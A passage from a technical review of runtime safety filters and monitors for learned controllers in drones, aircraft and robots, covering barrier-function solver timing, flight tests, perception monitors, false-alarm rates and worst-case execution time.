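iterations, where n is the number of constraints and the brackets mean rounding up. The other numbers in the problem make no difference. If no solution exists, the solver reports this after the same number of iterations, and the machine can switch to a backup controller in time.

A drone among four obstacles, with upper and lower limits on two accelerations, has eight constraints. For an accuracy of one in a million, the formula gives 108 iterations. Each iteration solves nine linear equations, which takes about 240 multiplications. The whole calculation therefore needs about 26,000 multiplications, some 1,500 times as many as the one-constraint formula. The Nordic microcontroller would take nearly 4 milliseconds at the speed it ran Cao and colleagues' policies. It would probably take longer in practice, since EIQP uses 64-bit numbers,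 which many microcontrollers can process only in software, and therefore slowly.

Wu and colleagues tested EIQP on a simulated car that follows a slower one and must stay at least 10 metres behind it. They compared it with two solvers from MATLAB, a widely used engineering program:

| Solver | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MATLAB, active-set | 0.297 ms | 0.252 ms |
| MATLAB, interior-point | 0.361 ms | 0.196 ms |
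| EIQP | 0.065 ms | 0.008 ms |

The small spread matters more here than the average. When the car's maximum braking force was reduced from 0.4 to 0.375 times its weight, the optimization problem had no solution, and EIQP reported this. EIQP also detected all of several hundred random problems without a solution, while MATLAB's solver and OSQP missed some. The iteration count is derived mathematically, but the times were measured on a Mac mini, so an engineer would still have to establish the worst-case execution time on the flight computer.

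### Formulas in place of a solver

Some engineers prefer to keep solvers out of the control loop. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note that engineers who use a solver in an aircraft must certify it for all possible flight situations. In their alternative, the best command is easy to compute once the program has identified the active constraints, which are those whose boundaries the command lies exactly on. Each set of active constraints has a formula much like the one above.

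A machine usually stays in the same situation for many control periods, so the filter assumes that the active constraints are the same as last time and computes the command from their formula. It then checks this assumption with two tests. The command must satisfy all the other constraints, and each constraint assumed to be active must push the command towards its own safe side rather than pull an already safe command back to the boundary. If both tests pass, the command is exactly the one a solver would have found. If either fails, the filter calls a solver or tries other sets of active constraints.

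In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the filter had to search for a new set in only 8 of 3,000 control periods. In another simulation, three quadrotors flew among 16 obstacles, under 54 barrier constraints and 18 motor limits. The filter called the solver in 112 of 2,000 periods and was on average 6.74 times faster than a solver that ran in every period.

However, a small computer with a deadline must be fast enough for the slowest period, so the average time is the wrong measure. In each of those 112 periods the filter ran its tests and then the solver as well, so its longest time was no shorter than before. Trying every set of active constraints would not help. The three quadrotors have nine command values, which allow nine active constraints, and there are about 85 billion ways to pick nine from 72. EIQP would bound the time, but by the same estimate as before it would need more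 than six seconds on the Nordic chip. The lower average helps battery life and training, where Mestres and colleagues filtered the commands of 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, but it does not allow a slower processor.

Their method also assumes that a solution always exists. For the aircraft, they ensured this with slack variables, which let the filter violate a constraint in return for a penalty. The penalty strongly discourages violations, but the filter no longer guarantees that the constraint holds.

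Cinun, Tamba and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform*, did without a solver entirely. A Stewart platform is a plate on six motorised legs, like the ones under flight simulators. They merged all the position limits into one barrier, and all the speed limits into another, with a soft minimum:

h̄ = −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−β·hⱼ)

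h̄ is never larger than the smallest hⱼ, so if h̄ is non-negative, the platform respects every limit. It can be smaller by up to (log N)/β for N limits, which excludes some of the permitted space. A larger β excludes less. With only two merged constraints, the desired command can violate neither, only the first, only the second, or both, and each of these four cases has its own formula.

In a 60-second test on a real platform, both this filter and a quadratic program kept the platform within its limits, which the unfiltered controller broke. While the filters were active, this filter's formulas took 0.58 milliseconds on average and the quadratic program took 4.98, about nine times as long. The longest times were 2.4 milliseconds for the formulas and 13.7 for the quadratic program. These times come from a laptop, not the platform's embedded computer. The formulas do almost the same work every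 time, so their longest time was probably four times the average because the laptop's other software interrupted them.

The formula for the fourth case divides by zero when the platform is at rest or when both constraints push in the same direction. Cinun and colleagues also left the motor limits to future work, and those limits made the drone's program unsolvable.

### Between two samples

The barrier condition guarantees safety if it is met at every instant, but a computer checks it only once per control period and keeps the command constant in between. The robot in the earlier example may approach a wall at speed αd from distance d. If it keeps that speed for a period T, it travels αdT, so it hits the wall within one period if αT is greater than 1. With α = 10 per second, a period of 50 milliseconds is short enough, but 167 milliseconds is too long. A slower computer therefore needs a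 smaller α, which keeps the machine further from its limits.

A second problem arises where the command has no immediate effect on h. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied a drone that moves only up and down, with its permitted heights and speeds bounded by an ellipse. Thrust changes the speed at once but the height only later. At zero vertical speed, thrust has no immediate effect on the ellipse function h, so a is zero in the inequality aᵀu ≥ b and every command passes. Very close to zero speed, a is tiny, and the correction formula divides by its square. The filter then alternates between doing nothing and correcting far too strongly.

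In simulation, even with a control period of 1 millisecond, the filter's output jumped between −3.20 and 2.04 while the policy's command stayed at −0.1, and the drone left the permitted set. On a real 33-gram Crazyflie with a control period of 167 milliseconds, the policy set the thrust 5 percent below the value needed to hover. The filter's thrust swung from 14 percent below that value to 37 percent above it, and the drone again left the set.

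Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which take little extra computing time:

1. The filter's objective gets a second term that pulls the command towards a known safe one, and this term grows as a approaches zero. On the Crazyflie, the swings shrank to between 0.2 percent below and 2 percent above the hover thrust, and the drone stayed in the set.
2. The designer rotates the ellipse, in this case by 30 degrees, so that the filter goes blind only in states where the policy is harmless. The swings disappeared and the drone stayed in the rotated set. The designer has to check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier.
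3. Several straight boundaries replace the ellipse, chosen so that thrust always affects them. The swings disappeared here too. The drone briefly left this smaller set but not the original one.

The third remedy excludes a large part of the permitted set. None of the three proves safety between samples. To prove it, the designer can tighten the barrier condition by the largest possible change in ḣ within a sampling period, or test the predicted next state directly. The direct test usually makes the optimisation nonlinear and much slower, according to Brunke and colleagues.

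### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

The largest machine to fly with such a filter is the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights in September 2024 during which their filter, Guardrails, completed 14 tests. The primary controller was a human pilot who was instructed to try to break the limits.

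Guardrails avoids the problem of missing solutions by building its barrier from a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It simulates this manoeuvre from the current state, as in the prediction method described earlier. The barrier h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, and it also accounts for whether the turn ends in a safe state. If h is non-negative, the aircraft can carry out at least one safe command, the backup's.

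Finding the nearest safe command would require the derivatives of h, which means working out how the whole simulated path shifts with each state variable. Singletary and colleagues considered this too slow for an aircraft model, so Guardrails mixes two commands instead:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

At the boundary h is 0 and λ is 1, so only the backup flies the aircraft. The backup's weight falls to 37 percent when βh is 1 and to less than 1 percent when βh is 5. The mixing takes a handful of multiplications. But λ depends only on the state, not on the pilot's command, so near a limit Guardrails also alters safe commands, which a filter that looks for the nearest safe command would leave unchanged.

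The tests covered three kinds of limit. The aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a geofence closed off part of the airspace. The load factor, the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity, had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails enforced this last limit by capping the command. Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot flew towards the geofence while descending towards the minimum altitude, and Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees until it flew along the fence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, just under the cap. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

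The aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude limits. It exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because the simple model in Guardrails omits the real control system's overshoot. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. Guardrails also began to intervene well above the floor. A stronger response near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

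The flights show that a barrier filter can handle a fast aircraft and a hostile primary controller, even when its model represents the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. But fourteen successes, if they were independent trials of the same kind, would rule out only failure rates above 28 percent, with 99 percent confidence. A learned policy could also behave differently from a pilot, for example by reversing its commands many times a second.

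### Where the filter ran

An F-16 has room for a large computer. Researchers who work with very small drones often run the filter on a computer on the ground and send the commands by radio, which makes the radio link part of the safety system. Experiments on real hardware therefore say different things about what a small onboard computer can do:

| Experiment | Where the filter ran | Control period | Result |
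|---|---|---|---|
| Singletary and colleagues, F-16 | on board | not given | altitude and geofence limits held |
| Liu and colleagues, quadrotor | on board | 4 ms | no collision |
| Cinun and colleagues, Stewart platform | timed on a laptop | not given | limits held |
| Brunke and colleagues, Crazyflie | not stated; position from external cameras | 167 ms | held only with the remedies |

The second row comes from *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, İdikut and colleagues, 2026). Most filters for quadrotors correct an acceleration and rely on a separate controller to tilt the drone to produce it. If the corrected acceleration is large, that controller may not achieve the tilt, and the drone can even flip over. The safety proof then applies only to a simplified model of the drone.

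Liu and colleagues filter the rotor thrust and the turning forces directly. A turning force changes the rotation rate, which changes the tilt, then the acceleration, the speed and the position. They therefore had to differentiate the distance to an obstacle four times before all the commands appeared in the condition. The drone had no collisions in 300 simulated environments with 12 to 28 obstacles each, or in the real flight, and the quadratic program finished within the 4-millisecond period. The filter corrected commands from a conventional optimising controller, so these flights do not test it against a learned policy either.

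### Barrier functions learned from data

When a machine is too complicated for engineers to find a barrier function by hand, they can train a neural network to serve as h, often together with the policy. Such a network can be small. For a satellite with six state variables, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons has about 2,000 parameters and fits in 8 kilobytes. But training does not ensure that the network meets the barrier condition everywhere, and with a wrong barrier function the filter can treat unsafe commands as safe.

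Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, first tried to verify such networks in advance. The verification program took 50 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of eight neurons was correct, and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It had found no answer after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, but it quickly found an error in a network with 16 layers.

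They instead check the barrier function during operation, and only where the machine is about to go. In every control period, the monitor bounds the machine's reachable set, allowing for any command within the policy's limits. If this set touches no unsafe state, the check is finished. Otherwise, the monitor finds where in the set the learned h is zero. The network consists of many linear pieces, one for each combination of active neurons, so on each piece the barrier condition reduces to a few linear inequalities. The monitor checks the first piece it finds and then its neighbours, in which one neuron has switched on or off. If a piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe such as a backup controller.

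For the warning to come in time, each check must finish within one control period. It must also look ahead two periods longer than the fail-safe needs, because one period passes during the check and another before the next result. If the period is 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 10 seconds, the check must look 10.2 seconds ahead.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another from 323 starting points. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond period, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. For the faulty 16-layer network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead. A barrier function with errors can thus still be good enough for the part of the state space a machine visits. Many of the additional warnings may have been false trips, since the reachable set grows with time and the satellite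 would have reached only a small part of it.

Some checks may miss their deadline even though the average check takes 16 milliseconds. Henzinger and colleagues warn that near the boundary of the permitted set, the monitor may have to check many pieces, which takes longer when the machine has the least time to spare. The fail-safe may also come too late if the machine is already close to leaving the set.

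## Monitors that watch the network and its inputs

All the monitors described so far check the machine's state, such as its position, speed or tilt, and rely on the sensors to measure it correctly. Some machines use a neural network to estimate part of that state from camera images. If the network estimates that an aircraft is on the runway's centre line when it is ten metres to the left, a Simplex monitor classifies the state as recoverable and a barrier filter calculates a comfortable margin. Their proofs still hold, but only for the estimated position.

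A second instrument, such as satellite navigation, can expose such an error by showing that the aircraft is off the centre line. But for many vision tasks, such as finding people on a landing pad, nothing else on board can do the network's job. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers can't use safety rules about the network's neurons instead, because a neuron's activity has no clear meaning for the aircraft's safety. The remaining option is to look for signs that the network's output may be wrong.

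### Conditions, inputs and the network itself

Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor by what each one checks.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which a learned component is meant to work, for example daylight and a height of 20 to 50 metres. An ODD monitor compares readings from other sensors with these limits. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software.

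An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input is unlike the network's training data. It learns from that data what is normal, and it looks only at the input. An image can meet every written condition and still be unfamiliar, for example if it shows a black runway and all the runways in the training images were grey.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's behaviour. The model scope is the set of all inputs for which the network's output is correct. Nobody can list this set, since that would require knowing the correct output for every possible input. The monitor therefore looks for typical signs of failure, such as unusual values inside the network, low confidence, or a detected object whose position jumps from one image to the next.

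Many published "OOD detectors" read the network's inner layers or its output. Dario and colleagues classify them as OMS monitors because an unusual value there can result from a strange image or from the network's error on an ordinary one.

### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on the first step of an automatic landing, in which a small network draws a box around the runway in a camera image. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's distance from the runway, two angles of its approach path, and its roll, pitch and yaw against limits that describe a cone in front of the runway. The written ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the image collection had no weather data.

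The OOD monitor calculated each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied its grey levels are) and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The OMS monitor used values from the network's last layer before the output. The researchers had grouped these values for all correct detections in training and recorded the smallest and largest value in each group. The monitor rejected a detection if its values fell outside the range of every group.

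The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in the training set. A result counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the box too inaccurately. Three scores, all shares of the total number of images, describe each monitor. Safety Gain counts wrong results that the monitor rejected, Residual Hazard counts wrong results that it accepted, and Availability Cost counts correct results that it rejected. The last column follows from these scores:

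| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct results that the network was only slightly more accurate on the accepted images than on all images. The network was wrong on 22 percent of the images outside the cone and 20 percent of those inside it, so this ODD was a poor predictor of where the network would fail. The OOD monitor was no better at separating correct results from wrong ones. Only the OMS monitor did noticeably better than rejecting images at random, since 38 percent of the results it rejected were wrong, compared with 18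 percent of those it accepted.

The three monitors' gains are nearly additive, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. But three monitors that rejected images at random would also produce nearly additive gains. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical systems.

### From a written condition to a running program

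Engineers can turn operating conditions into code with a stream language, which treats each sensor as a stream of values arriving over time. One such language is RTLola. A height limit of 20 to 50 metres takes three lines:

```
input height: Float64
trigger height < 20.0 "too low"
trigger height > 50.0 "too high"
```

The first line declares the sensor reading, and each trigger raises an alarm when its condition holds. A rule can also calculate new streams from existing ones. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that computes the average altitude over the last minute, once per second. A program for this rule can keep one sum and one count for each of the 60 seconds instead of storing every reading. This takes 480 bytes with 32-bit numbers, however often the sensor sends readings. RTLola's tools work out a monitor's memory needs before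 the flight.

The aircraft maker Volocopter used RTLola to recognise the flight phases of a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. Its engineers ran the same rules on recorded flights, in simulation, on the aircraft's hardware and finally during a test flight, changing only the code that feeds data to the monitor. Changing the rules between stages would have required validating them again.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate the triggers automatically from a model of the ODD. They can also generate earlier warnings, for example at 25 and 45 metres for altitude limits of 20 and 50 metres. An engineer still has to match each condition to a sensor by hand, and the units may differ. Their drone's log gives altitude in millimetres above sea level, so at an airfield 180 metres above the sea, the limits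 become 200,000 and 230,000 millimetres. Without this conversion, the upper limit would always trigger and the lower one never would.

Some conditions have no matching sensor. A drone can measure its height, but not directly how cloudy it is or whether it is over a city. Fog is particularly awkward because it can badly degrade vision networks, as Jünger, Torens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive*. Torens and colleagues conclude that the machine cannot safely use the network if the monitor cannot determine a condition or the sensor for it fails.

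Sensor errors also make it harder to tell whether a value has crossed a limit. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) extends RTLola to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. A reading of 49 metres with an error of up to 2 metres becomes the range from 47 to 51 metres. If the limit falls within that range, the designer has to decide whether to count the reading as a violation.

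A monitor can also compare sensors with each other. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). One rule calculates the helicopter's position from its measured acceleration and raises an alarm if the result differs from the satellite position by more than half a metre. As printed, the rule adds up the acceleration over the whole flight, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared would cause a false alarm after ten seconds (0.01 × 10²/2 = 0.5). A practical version would have to correct the calculated position regularly.

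The researchers compiled the rules into circuits for an FPGA, so the monitor took no processor time or memory from the flight software. Each of the three rule sets needed less than 600 bytes of memory. According to the design tool, each circuit would draw about 0.15 watts when idle and around 2 watts at its peak. A helicopter with a payload of 85 kilograms can easily supply that, but 2 watts is about 20 times what the microcontroller of a very small drone may use.

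### Looking for people on a landing pad

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a DLR flight test of ODD and OOD monitors. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land if there are people on the pad. Its network processed images from a downward-facing camera to detect people, at up to 15 images per second, on a Jetson Orin AGX that also ran the monitors.

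The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. It also included four overlapping zones on the airfield, one for each part of the mission. RTLola checked the height, speed and camera angle. The program calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's altitude.

In October 2022 the drone made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and took 6,993 images. The researchers labelled 587 of these by hand and calculated two scores. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were real mannequins, and recall is the share of the mannequins that it found:

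| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Here, unlike in the runway experiment, the written limits separated conditions in which the network worked well from those in which it worked badly. However, the size of the difference depends on the choice of flights. Half of them deliberately broke the limits, for example with an altitude of 80 metres or a camera tilt of 45 degrees. Even within the ODD, the network missed 13 percent of the mannequins, which is far too many for a decision to land.

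For the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The blur barely changed the images' brightness, saturation or entropy, but it removed most of the edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge score was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the other flights, so any threshold between these values would have caught the blur. The test covered one strong fault at one airfield, and a slight blur might be harder to distinguish from plain concrete.

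Such image checks are simple but still take computing time. At the network's input size of 1,280 × 960 pixels, 15 images per second amount to about 18 million pixels per second. A 128-MHz microcontroller would have about seven clock cycles per pixel to calculate all four properties.

The monitors marked the network's results as trustworthy or not on a video sent to an operator on the ground, but they were not connected to the autopilot. The flights therefore tested whether the limits were useful, but not whether the drone would have reacted safely to an alarm.

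### The shadow on the runway

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands.

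Schumann and NASA's He ran the system in a flight simulator to find out when it fails. The network had been trained on images from 9 a.m. It worked well around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera. This led to a rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The rule is easy to check, but engineers would probably not have thought of it without the simulations. It applies only in similar light, because shadows also depend on the season and the direction of the runway.

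The monitor, R2U2, checks such rules written in temporal logic, the notation designers also use for shields. One rule is that the aircraft must not be near the right edge and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. Others require the network's estimates to keep changing without jumping wildly. Many of the rules tolerate short violations, because He and Schumann found that stricter rules would cause too many false alarms.

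The system has two networks. The first performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. The second is less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt. R2U2 switches to the second network if dirt appears on one of those parts. If neither network meets the requirements, it switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule limits how often it switches back and forth.

The rule about the right edge uses the distance and heading that the network estimates. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line, the rule does not trigger as the aircraft leaves the runway. A separate navigation system supplies some other signals, such as the starting position, but He and Schumann do not treat its readings as verified. They also do not report how many failures the monitor prevents.

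### Trusted ranges in a circuit

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) puts an OMS monitor into an FPGA. The monitor checks eight numbers each time a network classifies an image. Two are the mean and spread of the input, three describe values inside the network, and three describe how confident the output is. Sateesan and Dushku used 50,000 ordinary images to set a range for each number in each class, such as "ship" or "dog". They chose the ranges so that about 1 percent of ordinary images would fall outside at least one of them.

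The circuit turns every range check into a comparison of bits. Take one number x and two classes. For the first class x should be above 1 and at most 5, and for the second it should be above 2 and at most 8. The circuit compares x with all four limits at once and writes a 1 for each limit that x exceeds:

| Value or class | x > 1 | x > 2 | x > 5 | x > 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
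| x = 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern for the first class | 1 | any | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern for the second class | 1 | 1 | any | 0 |

The value 3 fits both patterns, while 6 fits only the second. The patterns are called ternary because each position can be 0, 1 or "any". With ten classes, each number has 20 limits, so the eight numbers give 160 bits. The circuit compares these bits with all ten patterns at the same time and uses the result for the class that the network chose. This gives exactly the same answer as an ordinary range check.

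The researchers built the circuit on a PYNQ-Z2, a board whose chip combines an ARM processor with an FPGA. The limits and patterns take 720 bytes in total. The circuit uses about 7 percent of the chip's logic and none of its memory blocks or arithmetic units (DSPs), which remain free for the network. A decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the highest clock rate. The prototype calculates the eight numbers in software on the ARM processor, which takes additional time. The chip uses an estimated 151 milliwatts.

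The monitor worked best against damaged weights. Sateesan and Dushku flipped between 1 and 500 random bits in a network with 32-bit weights and tested 18 damaged versions. Eight had lost almost no accuracy, and the monitor flagged 1.0 to 1.1 percent of their results, about as many as for the intact network. The other ten had lost 50 to 74 percentage points, and it flagged 67 to 100 percent of their results. A checksum would also have detected the harmless flips. On a satellite, where reloading the network may take a lot of resources, reacting only to damage that reduces accuracy can be better.

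The 18 versions came from only three series of accumulating flips, so the ten harmful cases are not independent. With 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights, which are common on small computers, 500 random flips did almost no harm, so there was nothing to detect.

The monitor flagged only 13.6 percent of photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the network because it had learned to classify animals and vehicles. It flagged 76 percent of images with severely distorted contrast, because contrast directly affects the spread of the input, but only 15 percent of images with severe artificial fog. It also missed most adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. It flagged 16.1 and 1.3 percent of the successful attacks created with two standard methods.

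A more elaborate statistical test of the same eight numbers did worse on the house-number images, flagging 4.9 percent, and using 232 numbers raised this only to 5.4 percent. Some ordinary images also leave the network unsure, so a limit loose enough to accept them lets most of the house-number images through. A common overall score can hide this problem. On that score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of the eight numbers got 0.836 for telling house-number images from ordinary ones, but it caught only 2.8 percent of the house-number images at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

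The tests used an image classifier. A policy that outputs motor commands has no classes and usually no confidence values, so its monitor would need one set of ranges for all situations and would lose three of the eight numbers. In the tests, a single set of ranges detected damaged weights just as well, but that version still used all eight numbers.

### How often a monitor may be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds strict, but a control loop makes many decisions. At 50 decisions a second there are 180,000 in an hour, so 1 percent means 1,800 false alarms. Even a rate of one in 10,000 gives

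180,000 / 10,000 = 18 false trips an hour

if every alarm triggers the backup. To get down to one false trip in 100 hours, the monitor could be wrong only once in 18 million decisions.

Waiting for several alarms in a row can reduce false trips, but by less than it would if false alarms were independent. Two images taken 20 milliseconds apart are almost the same, so a puddle that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a trillion, which at 50 decisions a second means one false trip in about 630 years.

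Suppose one decision in 10,000 still gives a false alarm, but once an alarm has occurred, the next decision gives another with probability q. Alarms then come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − q). The number of runs per hour is 18 × (1 − q), and a share q² of them reaches a length of three:

| q | Runs of false alarms per hour | Runs of three or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 18 | 0.0000002 |
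| 0.5 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With q = 0.9, requiring three alarms prevents only about a fifth of the false trips. Waiting for the second and third alarms also takes 40 milliseconds. This delay adds about 17 centimetres to the stopping distance of the rover in the Simplex section, which drove at 2 metres per second and might be accelerating.

TERMon raises an alarm when two of the last three results are flagged. If false flags were independent, their measured rate of 1.03 percent would still cause about 38 separate false alarms an hour at 50 decisions a second. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six results would reduce this to one in 9.2 million decisions, or one every 51 hours. They note that this figure also assumes independence, and say designers should test such rules on recordings in their original order, because a shuffled set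 of test images cannot show how long runs of flagged results last.

Missed detections also come in runs. A drone hovering over a landing pad barely moves between the 15 images it takes in one second, so a person who is hard to recognise in the first may well remain so in the fifteenth. This weakens Torens and colleagues' expectation that the drone could find everyone on the pad by examining it many times. With a 13 percent miss rate per image, the chance of missing a person in all 15 would be about 5 in 100 trillion only if the misses were independent.

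### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

The runway researchers also added artificial fog, noise, blur and excess brightness to their test images, in three strengths. Three of the results for the OOD monitor show how poorly unfamiliarity can match error:

| Change to the images | Network wrong | Wrong, but accepted | Right, but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest level | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
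| Noise, weakest level | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Frosted-glass blur, middle level | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

In the fog, the network still found the runway in 71 percent of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those results. With the noise, it rejected nearly every image. The blur caused more errors than the fog or the noise, yet the monitor accepted most of the blurred images because their brightness, saturation, entropy and edges stayed within the usual ranges. The OMS monitor did not make up for this. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of the images, and the OMS monitor correctly rejected only 5 percent of all images.

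Errors are also common on familiar inputs. TERMon's network was wrong on 16 percent of ordinary test images, but the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the images, so it missed errors on at least 15 percent. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary images therefore does not measure how many errors a monitor misses on those images.

Not every error endangers the machine. Both runway-tracking networks made systematic errors in some positions, but the aircraft still steered satisfactorily because its controller tolerated them. Conversely, a rover may be too close to a wall to brake in time even when its sensor reading is entirely familiar and its network measures the distance perfectly.

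An alarm about an unfamiliar image is therefore weaker evidence of danger than an alarm about an unrecoverable state, and it may justify a milder response, such as slowing down or climbing away from the landing pad. If the machine does hand control to a backup, the backup must work without the suspect image. If the camera is the machine's only source of position, the backup loses the position estimate too. DLR's concept cancels the automatic landing and gives control to a human pilot, who also sees the camera image but can judge it independently of the network. A drone without a pilot needs a second sensor or a manoeuvre that is safe without an exact position.

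## Keeping the monitor on time and isolated from the policy

A monitor protects a machine only if it finishes before the next motor command is due. It often shares a processor, or at least a memory chip, with the learned policy. The policy can then delay the monitor or overwrite its data, even if it never issues an unsafe command. The safety proofs in the earlier sections assume that neither happens.

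### Why an average proves nothing

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, distinguish it from the longest time anyone has measured. Engineers can rarely test every input and every starting state of the processor, so the slowest run they measure is usually faster than the slowest run possible. Static analysis computes a bound without running the program, by examining all the paths it could take and using a model of the processor. The bound may be higher than necessary, but it is never too low if the model is correct.

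A low average run time does not guarantee that every result will meet its deadline. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image network on the main processor of a Jetson board, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per result. On an idle board, the average was 14.5 milliseconds. When other programs loaded the processor to 25 percent, the average rose to 33.4 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent of results took more than 111 milliseconds. Under a combined load on processor, memory, disk and radio, even the average exceeded the limit. The network's outputs stayed the same throughout, so an accuracy test would not have detected the delays.

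### What makes timing vary

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions. If an item is missing from it, the processor has to fetch the item from main memory, so the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, as Wilhelm and colleagues note. Assuming a miss every time isn't always safe, because a miss can sometimes lead to a shorter total time than a hit. The Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, for example, guesses which branch a program will take and loads instructions for it in advance. A cache miss can delay this loading until the right branch is known, while a hit lets the processor load the wrong instructions and push useful ones out of the cache.

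Processor cores also compete for main memory. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) flew a quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 3 and confined untrusted software to one of its four cores. When a program on that core kept reading or writing a large array, the quadcopter drifted and crashed, even though the program used no time on the flight controller's cores.

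A general-purpose operating system adds delays because it divides processor time among many programs. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of networks on one of the DIII-D fusion facility's computers. One network had to deliver a result every millisecond and took about 0.3 milliseconds on an idle core. With four busy programs on the same core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. With real-time priority, which makes Linux run it before ordinary programs, it missed none. However, real-time priority does not stop other programs from competing with the network for memory.

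A graphics processor (GPU) usually depends on the main processor to start each calculation and wait for the result. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Nvidia researchers Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) reserved one of the main processor's cores for this job while other cores ran programs that used the disk and memory heavily. One image network took a median of 0.83 milliseconds, but the slowest of 50,000 runs took 98 milliseconds longer than the fastest. The researchers then moved the whole loop onto the GPU, so that the main processor only had to start it once. This reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest runs to at most 86 microseconds for the five networks they tested.

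GPUs can also delay urgent work because they don't normally interrupt a running calculation. When Chen, Byun and colleagues added two large networks to a GPU that already ran several small ones, 8.8 percent of the results due every millisecond came late. But a GPU is sometimes at least as predictable as the main processor. In Swami's test, the same image network stayed near 10.6 milliseconds on the Jetson's GPU, however busy the main processor was.

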